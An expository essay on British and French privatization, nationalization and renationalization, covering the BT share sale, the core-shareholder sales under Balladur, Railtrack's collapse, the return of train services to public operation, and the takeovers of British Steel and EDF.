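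A strict cap also lowers what investors will pay for the company. A working party of civil servants, BT managers and others could not agree on X, partly because BT was obstructive, and the minister imposed a figure of 3. *The Privatisation of British Telecom (1984)*, a case study that draws on a reunion of people who worked on the sales, reports that the new regulator, Oftel, soon realized how much waste there was to cut. X rose to 4.5 in 1989 and 7.5 in 1993.

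Ministers then had to price the shares. They wanted a price they could defend in Parliament, but a failed sale would have endangered the whole program. BT's managers expected share options, so they stood to gain from a low valuation.

The government also tried to attract small investors and staff. It advertised on television, accepted payment in installments, and offered buyers either vouchers for their telephone bills or bonus shares if they kept their original shares for three years. Each employee could get 54 free shares and two more for every share bought, up to a limit.

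Finally, the state often kept a golden share, a special share that lets a government veto certain decisions of a firm it does not otherwise control. A government might use one to block a foreign takeover.

### The sale of BT in numbers

On November 16, 1984, the minister Geoffrey Pattie told Parliament that 3,012 million BT shares were on offer at 130p each (Hansard 1984). They made up 50.2 percent of the company, so the price valued all of BT at about £7.8 billion. At that price, the sale raised £3.916 billion. Net receipts were about £3.7 billion, before deducting the cost of vouchers and bonus shares (Hansard 1985).

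More than two million people applied for the one billion shares set aside for the public. Those who asked for 200 or 400 shares got all of them, those who asked for 1,200 got 600, and those who asked for more than 100,000 got none. About 222,000 employees, over 96 percent of those eligible, became shareholders, although their unions had campaigned against it.

Buyers paid 50p at first and owed the other 80p in two installments. Time's *Stocks Blast Off for British Telecom* reports that the price of these part-paid shares rose from 50p to 93p on December 3, the first day of trading. The gain was 86 percent of the deposit, but buyers still owed 80p, so the fair comparison is between 130p and 173p, a gain of 33 percent. The government had sold the shares for about three quarters of their market value and given up some £1.3 billion. Hansard (1984) records Labour members complaining on the first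 afternoon of trading that the government had sold BT at half price, which was an exaggeration.

The low price may also explain most of what BT's first investors later gained relative to the market. In a separate survey, *The UK's Privatisation Experiment* (2004), Parker found that someone who held the shares until April 1997 earned about 3 percentage points a year more than the stock market. An initial gain of 33 percent, spread over twelve years, adds about 2.4 points a year.

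The state kept 49.8 percent of BT, so it also benefited from the rise in the share price. It sold almost all of this stake in 1991 and 1993. The Treasury's list of sales in Hansard (1994) puts the total proceeds from BT at £14,654 million. Only 27 percent of that came from selling the first half of the company. Inflation and a rising stock market account for part of the difference between the two halves.

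### From aerospace to the railways

The early sales were small and mostly involved firms that already faced competition. The government sold British Aerospace first, in 1981, and sold the National Freight Corporation to its managers and workers in 1982. The sale of BT showed that the stock market could absorb a utility. The government then sold British Gas in 1986, British Airways, Rolls-Royce and the airports company BAA in 1987, British Steel in 1988, the water companies of England and Wales in 1989, and most of the electricity industry in 1990 and 1991. It sold the coal industry in 1994.

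The railways came last, between 1995 and 1997, and the government took them apart completely. Railtrack got the lines, signals and major stations, three companies leased out the trains, and twenty-five more ran passenger services. (Much of this has since gone back to public hands.)

Hansard (1996) gives total proceeds of £64.1 billion from April 1979 to March 1996, or £83.9 billion at 1996–97 prices. Nationalized industries accounted for 10.5 percent of GDP in 1979 and 3 percent in 1993. If their share had started at zero, the retained share would be 3 ÷ 10.5, or 29 percent. It started above zero, so the true figure is lower. If we assume a starting level of 2 percent of GDP, for instance, the retained share would be (3 − 2) ÷ (10.5 − 2), or 12 percent.

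The change in employment is less clear. Parker's survey cites a fall of 1.5 million in public sector jobs as a result of the sales, while the BT case study reports about 900,000 employees in the businesses transferred by 1992. Later sales explain some of the gap, and job cuts in state firms before their sale may explain more of it.

### Why it took so long and then went quickly

No law prevented governments from reversing nationalization before 1979. Conservative governments sold most of the steel companies back to private owners in the 1950s, and Labour nationalized the large ones again in 1967. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass a law to nationalize or privatize an industry, and there is no equivalent of a presidential veto. A later government could therefore renationalize a company as easily as an earlier one had sold it, which probably discouraged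 investors from buying.

Most politicians didn't think large sales were possible. Conservative researchers had studied the idea before Edward Heath became prime minister in 1970, but he left it out of his program. The party's 1979 manifesto promised to sell only aerospace, shipbuilding and shares in the freight corporation. The year before, Littlechild had deleted a chapter on privatization from a book because he feared nobody would take the book seriously.

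Financial pressures did much to change this. The nationalized industries earned a return on capital of between 0 and 2 percent, and people waited months for a telephone. BT needed heavy investment, but its borrowing counted as government borrowing, which ministers had promised to reduce. This accounting convention helped lead to BT's privatization. Officials considered letting BT issue its own bonds, but could not persuade the Treasury that the bondholders would bear any real risk. Kay recalls in *How the market proved no panacea for BT* that selling a majority stake then seemed the only solution, and adds that later accountants would have been more relaxed about keeping the debt off the government's books.

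The unions also lost ground. The defeat of the 1984–85 miners' strike weakened the strongest opponent of the government's industrial policy. At BT, ministers bypassed the union leaders by making an offer directly to their members. But the government did not sell the coal mines until almost ten years after the strike.

Time in office was probably the most important factor. The first BT bill lapsed when Thatcher called the 1983 election, and she could bring it back only because she won. The Conservatives also won in 1987 and 1992. Officials learned from each sale. In 1982 they priced the scientific firm Amersham so low that investors applied for about thirty times as many shares as were available, and then priced the oil company Britoil so high that its sale nearly failed. Gerry Grimstone, a Treasury official, worked on more than twenty sales. The British experience suggests that governments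 can get better at giving up control with practice, as Higgs argued they do at exercising it.

Nigel Lawson, chancellor from 1983 to 1989, hoped that new shareholders would make the sales permanent, because the more widely shares were spread, the fewer people would support a party committed to taking them back. Such a lock-in works against state control. The proportion of adults who owned shares rose from about 7 to 25 percent during the 1980s. The Christian Science Monitor's *British Telecom stock sale has Labour saying 'Hold the phone'* (1984) reported that Labour was threatening to renationalize BT. When Labour returned to power in 1997, it left the utilities in private hands and charged them a one-time tax of £5.2 billion on their past profits.

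Small shareholders were probably not the decisive reason privatization wasn't reversed. About 500,000 of BT's 2.2 million original shareholders had sold their shares within six months, and private investors' share of the stock market fell from 28 percent in 1989 to under 17 percent in 1997. Opinion polls often showed a majority against privatization even in the 1980s. The cost of buying the companies back at market prices and Labour's wish to win an election after four defeats seem at least as important.

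### Whether it worked, and for whom

The most careful favorable study is Newbery and Pollitt's *The Restructuring and Privatisation of Britain's CEGB* (1997), which examined the state board that generated and transmitted public electricity in England and Wales until 1990. They used social cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the gains and losses to everyone affected, compared with an estimate of what would have happened without the change. Their central estimate was a permanent cost reduction of 5 percent a year. The main benefits came from more efficient power stations, a move away from nuclear power, and lower emissions. They weighed these against more expensive imports of French electricity, the cost of the restructuring itself, and gas-fired plants that companies built too early.

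Consumers did not receive most of the gains at first. The government had created so few generating companies that they could widen the gap between their prices and their costs, according to Newbery (2004) in *Electricity liberalisation in Britain*. About a quarter of the net gains went abroad, according to *The Restructuring and Privatization of the U.K. Electricity Supply*. Parker also cites Domah and Pollitt, who studied the regional electricity companies and found a clear net benefit, but calculated that consumers would not begin to gain until 2000.

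Florio's *The Great Divestiture* applied the same general method to the whole program and judged it much less favorably. According to Parker's summary of an earlier version, Florio found no noticeable effect on trends in productivity, employment or prices after allowing for technology and the prices of fuel and other inputs. Shareholders gained £14 billion at taxpayers' expense. Consumers received a permanent price reduction worth less than £1,000 per person, and the overall effect on the distribution of wealth was probably regressive. Florio called the effect on efficiency modest. But £1,000 for each of roughly 58 million people would be £58 billion, so even half that would matter to consumers.

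*The Missing Shock*, by Florio and Grasseni, looked for an effect of privatization on national output in quarterly data from 1979 to 1999. It used sale proceeds to measure privatization, which is a weak measure because selling a firm too cheaply reduces proceeds but changes ownership just as much.

These findings differ partly because Newbery and Pollitt studied an industry that the government split up and opened to some competition during the sale, while Florio's average includes firms sold as monopolies. Labor productivity at BT and British Gas grew more slowly after their sales, and growth sped up only when competition and tighter price caps arrived in the 1990s, reaching about 15 percent a year at BT. The water companies faced almost no competition, and average household bills rose by more than 40 percent after adjusting for inflation. Parker concludes that competition is the most reliable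 way to improve performance, followed by good regulation and then a change of ownership.

The harder dispute is about when to start measuring privatization's effects. British Steel improved sharply in its last years under the state, then fell back relative to foreign steelmakers after its sale. Lawson credited privatization with the improvement, arguing that the prospect of a sale had motivated managers and changed the unions' attitudes. A skeptic would say the state had shown it could reform a firm without selling it. The same figures fit both accounts. The evidence that competition needed privatization is somewhat better. In the early 1980s the government tried to let new firms into gas and electricity while keeping its own, and the results were very disappointing.

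People who bought shares in the regional electricity companies in 1990 and held them until April 1997 earned an average of 38 percent a year after inflation, and those who bought water shares earned 24 percent. Parker thinks lax regulation and the government's failure to foresee how far costs could fall both contributed to these returns. A lower return would probably still have attracted buyers.

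### How much control the state gave up

The sales left electricity, gas and water with less public ownership than before 1945. Councils had owned much of the supply before the state nationalized or reorganized it, and the government sold these businesses to private investors. The retained share is therefore negative for ownership of these utilities.

Regulation expanded during privatization. Littlechild had described the price cap as a means of "holding the fort until competition comes," and expected it to last only a few years. But the government set up regulators like Oftel for gas, water, electricity and rail, and Oftel's successor still regulates BT. Not all of this regulation is left over from state ownership, because private utilities had also faced price controls before nationalization. The new regulators are also more independent of ministers than the nationalized boards were.

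Some of the businesses could not manage without the state. Railtrack collapsed in 2001, and the nuclear generator British Energy and the air traffic control service both asked the government for financial help.

Golden shares were the most direct control that remained. The government issued 51 of them, and Hansard (1998) lists 20 that it still held in November 1998, of which 17 had no time limit. BT's was no longer among them. A golden share costs almost nothing to keep, which may be why so many lasted. Ministers did not always use them. In 1989 they gave up the one in Jaguar early so that Ford could buy the company.

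The European Court of Justice eventually limited the control that governments could keep over privatized firms. The rules of BAA, the privatized airport company, required the government's consent to wind up the company or dispose of an airport, and barred anyone from acquiring more than 15 percent of the votes. *The Court Finds Against the Spanish and United Kingdom Rules* (2003) announced the court's ruling that this broke European Union law on the free movement of capital. Britain had argued that BAA's rules were a matter of private company law, and had declined to claim that any public interest justified them. The court accepted that a state may keep some influence over a privatized firm that provides strategic or public services, but only if the restriction goes no further than necessary. Where the state requires prior approval, it must base its decisions on objective criteria that firms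 know in advance, and those affected must be able to challenge the decisions.

The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA* reported that the ruling could end the golden shares in 24 other British companies. Hansard (2003) shows that ministers still held more than a dozen nine days later, including those in the defense manufacturers BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce. Davies thought the European Commission was unlikely to pursue the defense cases, and the government still holds both shares.

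## French nationalization in 1982 and reprivatization from 1986

In February 1982, a left-wing French government nationalized many of the country's biggest industrial and financial firms. A right-wing government began reprivatization, the sale of firms that had been private before, in November 1986. Several of the original companies still existed by then, whereas in Britain most had disappeared by the time of the sales. The French case therefore helps to show how much the survival of the original companies matters.

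### The law and the price

According to a 1990 French Senate report, the new government justified its nationalization program in 1981 by citing the economic crisis, but the left had drawn up the program ten years earlier. Parliament passed a first version of the law on December 18, 1981. It covered five industrial groups, 36 banks and two financial holding companies, Paribas and Suez. The industrial groups were Saint-Gobain (glass), CGE (electrical equipment), Thomson-Brandt (electronics), Péchiney (aluminum) and Rhône-Poulenc (chemicals).

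Opposition members, including future prime minister Jacques Chirac, asked the Constitutional Council, which can review French laws before they take effect, to strike the law down. In its *Décision n° 81-132 DC du 16 janvier 1982* (1982), the Council accepted parliament's judgment that nationalization was necessary to fight the crisis and unemployment, because it saw no obvious error in it. But the Council found the price unfair under the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which requires fair compensation paid in advance.

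The first formula gave half the weight to a company's average share price from 1978 to 1980, a quarter to its net book assets, and a quarter to ten times its average annual profit. The Council objected that this ignored inflation, left out the assets and profits of subsidiaries, and deprived shareholders of their 1981 dividends. It did allow the state to pay in bonds, because the holders could sell them immediately and would earn the market rate on government debt. The state was to redeem the bonds in fifteen yearly installments.

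The law of February 11, 1982, used a simpler formula for listed companies. It added the 1980 dividend to the highest monthly average share price between October 1980 and March 1981, before the left came to power, and raised the total by 14 percent for inflation. For CGE this gave (406.40 + 25.50) × 1.14, or about 492 francs a share, compared with 334 under the first formula. Rhône-Poulenc's shareholders received less under the new formula, 121 francs a share instead of 136.

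Dailly, Chérioux and Fourcade (1982) report in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission spéciale chargée d'examiner le projet* that the total cost rose from about 35.5 to 43 billion francs. They wrote for the Senate's right-wing majority and thought the price was still too low for many firms. The investment bank Merrill Lynch, for example, had valued a CGE share at 830 to 920 francs.

The ruling also brought three more banks into state ownership. The Council struck down an exemption for banks owned by cooperatives but upheld one for foreign-owned banks because nationalizing them might have caused trouble abroad.

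### Four years under the state

The law provided for state-appointed administrators to run the companies until new boards were in place. Some managers stayed on, including Roger Fauroux, who had headed Saint-Gobain since 1980. President François Mitterrand told his ministers that the industrial firms must have complete autonomy, but he also expected the firms to contribute to employment, investment and research.

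The government tried to reconcile these aims in "plan contracts," which most of the industrial groups signed in 1983. Blin, Chamant and colleagues (1985), in *Rapport d'information sur le contrôle des entreprises publiques*, found that neither side faced any penalty for breaking them. They concluded that the government had in the end replaced its many objectives with the simple rule that firms should balance their books. (Their report also came from the Senate's finance committee, which was hostile to nationalization.)

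Encaoua and Santini (1989), in *Les privatisations en France*, calculate that the state put 20 billion francs of new capital into the nationalized firms between 1982 and 1984, whereas private shareholders had put in about 1.5 billion between 1975 and 1981. The firms also raised money from private investors by selling certificates that paid a return but carried no voting rights.

The government also reorganized the firms. It regrouped the chemical industry into three specialized parts, and CGE and Thomson agreed to combine their telephone businesses under CGE. Saint-Gobain gave up its move into computers. So when the state later sold the companies, they had the same names, but some were in different businesses.

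The constitution requires parliament to set the rules for moving firms from the public to the private sector. The Constitutional Council struck down three articles of the first nationalization law because they let the firms' boards sell foreign subsidiaries at their own discretion. The government then dropped the articles and promised a separate law, which parliament did not pass until 1986. Until then, the public sector could legally grow but not shrink. This restriction did not hold in practice, even while the left was in power, because state firms sold subsidiaries anyway and parliament legalized the sales afterwards.

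Most of the firms were in good condition by 1986. Four groups, including the carmaker Renault and two steel companies, accounted for most of the public industrial sector's losses that year, and the government did not try to sell any of them at first.

### The sales of 1986 and 1987

The right had promised to reverse the nationalizations from the start. A week after the nationalization law took effect, Lombard proposed repealing it in *Proposition de loi tendant à abroger la loi de nationalisation n° 82-155* (1982). Chirac became prime minister after the right won the parliamentary election of March 1986, but Mitterrand remained president. In July Mitterrand refused to endorse the privatization plans, as The Press reported in *Mitterrand and his Govt on collision road* (1986). He could refuse to sign a government decree but could not veto a law, so the government passed the same rules through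 parliament by August 6.

The two laws of 1986 listed 65 firms to sell by March 1, 1991. Together the firms were worth an estimated 275 billion francs and made up almost half of the public sector. An independent commission of seven set a minimum price for each firm, and the finance minister, Édouard Balladur, then set the actual price. The law reserved up to 10 percent of each offer for employees and limited foreign buyers to 20 percent. The state could also keep a golden share that let it block any holding of 10 percent or more, but this right expired after five years, unlike the rights attached to most British golden shares.

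The government sold Saint-Gobain first, at the end of 1986, and 1.5 million people bought shares. Paribas followed in early 1987 with 3.8 million buyers, who received an average of only four shares each. According to Encaoua and Santini, shares from each of these early sales first traded at 5 to 80 percent above the offer price. A family of four that took part in every sale from December 1986 could have made about 7,500 francs by May 1987, according to figures quoted in *Las privatizaciones en Francia*.

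Between November 1986 and December 1987 the sales brought in 90 billion francs, of which the state kept 71 billion after costs and new capital for some of the firms. It spent 50 billion on repaying public debt, including 5 billion toward the cost of the 1982 nationalization. Most of the fifteen installments on the compensation bonds were still due when the sales began, so the state was still paying Saint-Gobain's former shareholders when it sold the company.

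#### The core shareholders

With so many small shareholders, a privatized company would have been an easy target for a takeover. Balladur therefore sold part of most companies directly to a group of large investors, known as the *noyau dur* or hard core. He drew up the conditions for each company and made the final choice of investors himself. The investors had to keep 80 percent of their shares for two years, and for three more years could sell them only with the board's consent.

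The Socialists accused Balladur of handing the firms to his political friends. He answered that he did not have 52 friends, the number of investors chosen for five of the firms. He also pointed out that the previous government had appointed some of the heads of the investing companies. Saint-Gobain had no formal core of investors, but at Société Générale, a large bank, a core of 21 investors held about 30 percent of the shares.

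### The halt and the resumption

The stock market crash of October 1987 coincided with the sale of Suez and largely stopped the privatization program. By then the state had sold firms with a market value of 117 billion francs. Mitterrand won re-election in 1988 promising neither to nationalize nor to privatize, a policy the French called "ni-ni." The left returned to government but did not try to take back the firms the right had sold.

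The state had not owned any of the seven large groups before 1982. By 1988 it had sold Saint-Gobain, CGE, Paribas and Suez and still owned Thomson, Péchiney and Rhône-Poulenc. It had therefore kept 43 percent of the groups by number, but only about 30 percent when weighted by the compensation it had paid for each, because the groups it had sold were larger on average.

The "ni-ni" policy was loosely applied. A 1993 French Senate report criticized the left for finding pragmatic ways around the law. The right won again that year, and economy minister Alphandéry (1993), in *Projet de loi de privatisation*, called privatizing state firms in competitive markets a major priority. Like Chirac, he had signed the 1981 challenge to the nationalization law. The Los Angeles Times' *French Plan to Privatize Banks, Other State Firms* reported that the plan covered 21 firms, including Renault and Air France.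 The government sold the bank BNP and Rhône-Poulenc that autumn and Péchiney two years later. Of the seven groups, only Thomson then remained, about 8 percent of the total by 1982 price.

### Why some sales came sooner than others

| Firm | Taken | Main sale | Years between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saint-Gobain | 1982 | 1986 | 4 |
| CGE, Paribas, Suez | 1982 | 1987 | 5 |
| Rhône-Poulenc | 1982 | 1993 | 11 |
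| Péchiney | 1982 | 1995 | 13 |
| Société Générale | 1945 | 1987 | 42 |
| BNP | 1945 | 1993 | 48 |

A change of majority explains the timing of reprivatization better than anything specific to France. In both France and Britain, the shortest delay occurred when a party that had opposed a nationalization won the next election. Britain sold British Aerospace only four years after nationalizing it, but kept coal, gas and electricity in state hands for about forty years. France also kept its older state banks for more than forty years. The change of majority also explains why Rhône-Poulenc and Péchiney, which the state took under the same law as Saint-Gobain, were sold later. The government ran out of time before the 1988 election, and its successor did not want to sell.

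The survival of the French firms as ordinary companies under commercial law matters more for what happened after the election. Chirac's government began its first large sale about eight months after taking office, while Thatcher's needed almost two years for British Aerospace and more than five for BT. British ministers first had to turn public corporations into companies. *La dimension sociale des nationalisations de 1982* notes that the French firms nationalized that year did not receive a special status that would have set them apart from the rest of the economy.

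The comparison with BT is not quite fair, however, because the French government mostly chose firms that already had competitors. It did not need to write licenses or create a regulator for each one, as Britain did for its utilities. (France kept its electricity company, EDF, wholly state-owned until 2005, and has since returned it to full state ownership.)

Recent market prices probably did little to help the government price the firms for sale. The prices used for compensation were more than five years old by the time of the sales, and the firms had changed a great deal since. The non-voting certificates of Saint-Gobain, Paribas and Suez had a current market price, but it was well below what ordinary shares would have fetched. Share prices rose sharply on the first day of trading, which suggests that the government had trouble setting the right price or preferred a low one.

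Former owners seem to have played almost no part in reprivatization. The state had paid them in tradable bonds, so they had no claim to the firms and no right to buy them back. The American railroad companies had kept title to their lines and pressed for their return, but in France opposition politicians kept pressing for the firms to be sold. Experienced managers presumably made the firms easier to sell, but that does not explain why a firm like Péchiney stayed in state hands for thirteen years.

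### Profits before and after the sales

Encaoua and Santini give the net profits of the main privatized firms, in millions of francs.

| Firm | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saint-Gobain | 753 | 1,451 | 2,772 |
| CGE | 761 | 1,159 | 1,832 |
| Société Générale | 1,308 | 2,302 | 2,376 |
| Paribas | 1,350 | 1,680 | 1,725 |
| Suez | 657 | 1,262 | 997 |

These combined profits rose by 63 percent in 1986, when the state owned the firms for nearly the whole year, and by 24 percent in 1987, so most of the improvement came before the sales. The prospect of a sale may have contributed, as with British Steel, and the world economy was also improving. Blin and colleagues linked Rhône-Poulenc's recovery under the state to an upturn in the world chemical industry. Encaoua and Santini, however, thought the privatized firms had become more flexible, because they bought and sold businesses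 more freely than firms the state still owned.

*Efficiency of French Privatizations* followed a sample of privatized firms over seven years and did not confirm the positive effect that researchers usually attribute to privatization. The size of the effect depended on some of the other factors examined, which included firms' governance and strategy. The study covers only the return to private ownership. Judging the whole cycle would also require comparable accounts from the 1970s, which would be hard to obtain for groups that exchanged whole divisions in the meantime.

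### What did not return

Reprivatization did not restore the earlier ownership structure. Millions of small investors now held shares, though many soon sold them, and the large blocks belonged to companies that a minister had chosen. Many of these companies also owned shares in one another. In April 1988, for example, Société Générale held 5.8 percent of CGE, and companies that Paribas controlled held 8 percent of Paribas itself.

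The state still owned some of the privatized firms' new shareholders, so a count of privatized firms would leave out its indirect holdings. BNP and the insurer UAP, which the government had not yet sold, together held about 6 percent of Saint-Gobain.

Encaoua and Santini thought that the finance ministry still had an indirect say in who ran the privatized groups, and doubted that the groups made major strategic decisions without its explicit or tacit approval. They also worried that the cores protected managers from takeovers, so shareholders could do little about a badly run firm. Balladur had described the cores as temporary, but about ten years after the first sales, Euromoney's *learning to love shareholders* still described blocks of up to 30 percent held by friendly companies.

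This influence may not have come from the nationalization. Encaoua and Santini feared a return to the years before 1982, when ministers' offices and a few financial holding companies planned the big industrial mergers out of public view. If they were right about those years, the state already had much of this informal power when the firms were privately owned, and the sales restored it along with private ownership.

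## Renationalization after privatization

Renationalization occurs when a state takes back ownership or operation of something it had privatized. Britain and France have both taken back businesses they sold after 1979, so privatization is not necessarily permanent. Britain's railways are the most useful case because the track and the train services returned to the state in different ways and at very different costs.

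### The track

The government sold Railtrack, the track owner, for £1,904 million in 1996. By 1999 the stock market valued it at £8 billion, according to the European Services Strategy Unit's *Railtrack PLC replaced by Network Rail* (2012).

Railtrack knew little about what it owned. The government had sold the maintenance work to other firms, and many of British Rail's engineers had moved to those firms. According to the National Audit Office's *Network Rail* (2004), Railtrack paid them fixed prices without a clear idea of what work they were doing, and it had no register of the condition of its assets. In October 2000 a train derailed on a broken rail at Hatfield, killing four people. Railtrack did not know where else the track might fail, so it imposed widespread speed limits and replaced a great deal of track. It paid heavy penalties for the resulting delays, while the expected cost of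 one major upgrade rose from £2.1 billion to about £8 billion.

In 2001 the government brought forward £1.5 billion of funding and then stopped supporting Railtrack. The government told the High Court that the company would be £700 million short by December 8 and £1.7 billion short by the end of March (Hansard, 2001). On October 7 the court put Railtrack into railway administration, a form of insolvency in which court-appointed managers keep the trains running. Railtrack's chief executive called this "renationalisation by the back door," and Railway Gazette pointed out that it was far worse for shareholders than nationalization, where the state customarily pays fair compensation.

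The government sponsored a new company, Network Rail, to take over the track rather than bring it into open state ownership. Network Rail had no shareholders, but had 114 members representing passengers, train companies and others. It made the only bid. A possible rival dropped out, partly because ministers had said they preferred a company of this kind and partly because Railtrack's records were so poor. Network Rail took over the business in October 2002, paying £500 million for the shares, about a quarter of what the government had received in 1996. It also assumed £6.3 billion of debt, up from £585 million at privatization.

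Ministers wanted Network Rail to count as a private company, although a public agency supported its borrowing and bore the risk that shareholders would normally bear. The National Audit Office noted that this support cost more than direct government funding. European accounting rules then changed, and the national statistics office classified Network Rail as part of central government from September 1, 2014. In *ONS decision on the classification of Network Rail*, the transport secretary, McLoughlin (2013), told Parliament that the decision would add about £30 billion of net debt to the public books but would not affect fares, timetables or safety. Because of the reclassification, Network Rail stopped issuing its own debt and began borrowing directly from the government.

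The renationalization is therefore hard to date. The private owners lost possession of the track in 2001 and title in 2002, but the national accounts treated it as private until 2014, when accounting rules led to Network Rail being classified as part of the public sector. Such rules had also helped bring about the privatization of British Telecom in 1984.

### The train services

The *Railways Act 1993* handed the running of passenger trains to private companies under contracts called franchises. A public operator could step in only as a last resort. But when Labour took office in July 2024, the state was already running four of the fourteen English operators under contract to the transport department, including those on the east coast main line and in much of northern England.

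The *Passenger Railway Services (Public Ownership) Act 2024* removed the preference for private operators. When a private operator's contract ends, ministers must now award the next one to a public company, unless the transfer has to wait for practical reasons. Conservative MPs opposed the bill, which passed its main Commons vote by 351 to 84 (Benson, 2024, *Passenger Railway Services (Public Ownership) Bill 2024-25*).

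The first two contracts to expire under the new law were South Western Railway's on May 25, 2025, and c2c's on July 20, according to UK Parliament records. Chiltern Railways followed on September 20, 2026, bringing the number of publicly owned operators to ten of fourteen, according to the Department for Transport's *Transfer of Chiltern Railways’ services into public ownership* (2026). Great Western is due to transfer on December 13, 2026, and Avanti West Coast on March 7, 2027. East Midlands will follow on May 30, according to Hutchinson's *All Bedford train services set for public ownership from May 2027* (2026). The government expects to finish the transfers by the end of 2027 and to combine track and trains in a new public body, Great British Railways.

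Private companies will still own most of the trains and lease them to operators. These companies have paid their shareholders more than £2.5 billion over the past decade, according to *The Railways Bill must secure public ownership of rolling stock* (2026), an article by the campaign group Association of British Commuters. The government has said only that it will consider buying new trains. Freight companies and a few passenger operators that run without a government contract will also stay private.

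The reversal could itself be undone. A second campaign group, We Own It, claims that the Railways Bill now before Parliament would remove the rule that train operators must be wholly public. Even if the group is wrong about this bill, a later majority could repeal the 2024 law.

### Why letting the contracts expire was cheap

The train companies had very little for the state to buy. Under the contracts in force in 2024, the government covered an operator's legitimate costs, kept the fares and paid a management fee, which was the operator's only possible source of profit. The operators put in no capital. The minister could also end most contracts on about twelve weeks' notice once a minimum term had passed, and the last of these minimum terms ran out in October 2027.

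Letting contracts expire spared the state from compensating operators for lost fees. Transport minister Mather (2026), in *Department for Transport*, estimated that the state would save £110–150 million a year in fees. If that covers the ten operators that were private in 2024, the average fee was £11–15 million a year. Compensating an operator for the fees lost by ending its contract three years early could therefore have cost roughly £33–45 million.

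The state still had to pay for the handovers. The Department for Transport's impact assessment, *The Passenger Railway Services (Public Ownership) Bill* (2024), estimated a saving of £737 million over ten years, net of these costs, compared with £518 million if the state waited until Great British Railways existed. The £219 million difference comes from ending the fees sooner.

These estimates do not show that public operators run trains better. Officials estimated only the fees and the handover costs, and assumed that good management could avoid any loss of efficiency from the lack of competition. Rail Partners, which represents private operators, argued that costs would rise. Even a small increase in running costs could outweigh the saved fees, since the fees are a minor part of the railway's costs.

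It also helped that the state-owned company taking over the services had already absorbed four operators, so it had a tested procedure and could plan a transfer every few months. Most staff moved to it along with the trains. Railtrack's successor had a much harder start because the earlier sale had scattered the engineers it needed.

The COVID-19 pandemic had made the 2024 policy easier. Before it, private operators carried most of the risk of rising costs and often much of the risk of low fare revenue. When passenger numbers collapsed in 2020, the government took on nearly all of that risk, and it kept most of it afterwards. A supporter of the ratchet thesis could fairly count this as an emergency measure that outlasted the emergency. But the government had commissioned a review of the franchise system in 2018, after several franchises ran into trouble, so the old contracts might not have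 lasted anyway.

### Buying electricity companies back

The French state bought out the other shareholders of the electricity company EDF at a stock market price. It had sold a minority stake in 2005, when small investors paid €32 a share. In 2022, with energy prices soaring and many of EDF's reactors shut for repairs, it offered €12 a share for the roughly 16 percent it did not own. The purchase, completed in June 2023, cost about €9.7 billion, including bonds convertible into shares.

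EDF's minority shareholders objected that the state, as buyer, had helped lower the share price. Earlier in 2022 the government had protected consumers by limiting electricity bills and making EDF sell more power cheaply to its competitors. The state answered that its offer of €12 a share was about 50 percent above the market price just before it announced its plan. Both points are correct, which makes the market price an awkward standard when the buyer also regulates the firm. The buyout changed control less than its cost suggests, since the state already held about 84 percent of the shares and chose the company's head.

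Britain bought its electricity system operator from National Grid for £630 million in 2024. The operator balances supply and demand from moment to moment and helps plan the network, but it does not own the power lines. National Grid had made it a legally separate company in 2019, which made it much easier to value and transfer. The main argument for the purchase was that a company that builds power lines may have a conflict of interest if it also advises on how many the country needs.

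A Conservative government proposed nationalizing Britain's electricity system operator and passed the law for it in 2023, and Labour completed the purchase from National Grid on October 1, 2024. Unlike the sales of the 1980s, this purchase did not depend on which party held office, probably because the business was small and the reason for buying it was technical.

### Steel and water companies in trouble

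British Steel fits the ratchet thesis more closely than any of these cases. The state sold the company in 1988, and after several changes of owner the Chinese group Jingye bought what remained of it in 2020 for about £70 million, according to DW. In 2025 Jingye said it was considering closing the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. On April 12 Parliament passed an emergency law that let ministers run the works while Jingye kept its shares.

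This temporary control lasted fifteen months and ended in nationalization. The new law received royal assent on July 15, 2026, and took effect the next day, as Railway PRO's *British Steel enters public ownership to safeguard UK steel industry* (2026) reports. By contrast, the American government returned the railroads in 1920 to owners who wanted them back and could run them. British Steel was losing money, and returning it to an owner that had considered closing the furnaces would have brought back the problem that led to the takeover.

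By June 18, 2026, possession alone had cost the government £555 million for wages, raw materials and other working capital, about eight times what Jingye had paid for British Steel. The Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026) put the continuing cost at £1.3 million a day and found no credible plan for making the company sustainable. The government has not ruled out private investment later, according to SteelOrbis' *UK government nationalizes British Steel to safeguard domestic steelmaking*.

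An independent valuer will decide whether Jingye receives any compensation. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Commons that the amount "could be nil." In a statement carried by AAP, Jingye complained that the government had taken away its shareholder rights and then refused reasonable compensation on the grounds that the company had no value. A firm that needs more than a million pounds a day to stay open may be worth nothing to a buyer, although Jingye could reply that the firm's land and equipment would sell for something.

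Thames Water, the largest water company the government sold in 1989, faces the same question. In February 2025 the High Court approved an emergency loan of up to £3 billion, and in June the American investment firm KKR withdrew from a plan to invest new capital. Senior lenders then offered to take over the company, while ministers prepared for special administration, the water industry's version of the procedure they had used on Railtrack. It would let administrators run the company without the state having to buy it first.

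Ministers have put the cost of renationalizing the whole English water industry at about £100 billion, based on the regulator's running total of what the companies have invested. Critics reply that shares in a nearly insolvent company are worth far less than its past investment, and that lenders could bear some of the loss. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much the government chooses to compensate investors, and paying them much less would probably make borrowing more expensive for other utilities.

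### Paris and the terms of reversal

Paris took back its water supply on January 1, 2010. Since 1985 two private companies, now known as Veolia and Suez, had each distributed water on one side of the Seine. The city had never sold its pipes, so it could let the companies' 25-year contracts expire without having to buy back a network. It gave the work to a public company, Eau de Paris, which reported savings of about €35 million in its first year and cut the price of water by 8 percent in 2011. Some of the savings came from merging separate businesses, and one city's experience cannot show that public operation is generally cheaper.

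The cases differ most in when the private right ended, what the state had to pay, and whether it had people who could do the work.

| What the state took back | When the private right ended | Rule on payment | Skills on the public side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British rail track | On insolvency | Price agreed with the parent company | Many engineers gone |
| English train services | When each contract expires | Handover costs only | An experienced public operator |
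| EDF minority shares | No end date | Offer above the market price | Kept within the company |
| Electricity system operator | No end date | Negotiated price | Came with the company |
| British Steel | No end date | Independent valuation | Came with the company |
| Paris water | On expiry in 2009 | No network to buy | Partly kept by the city |

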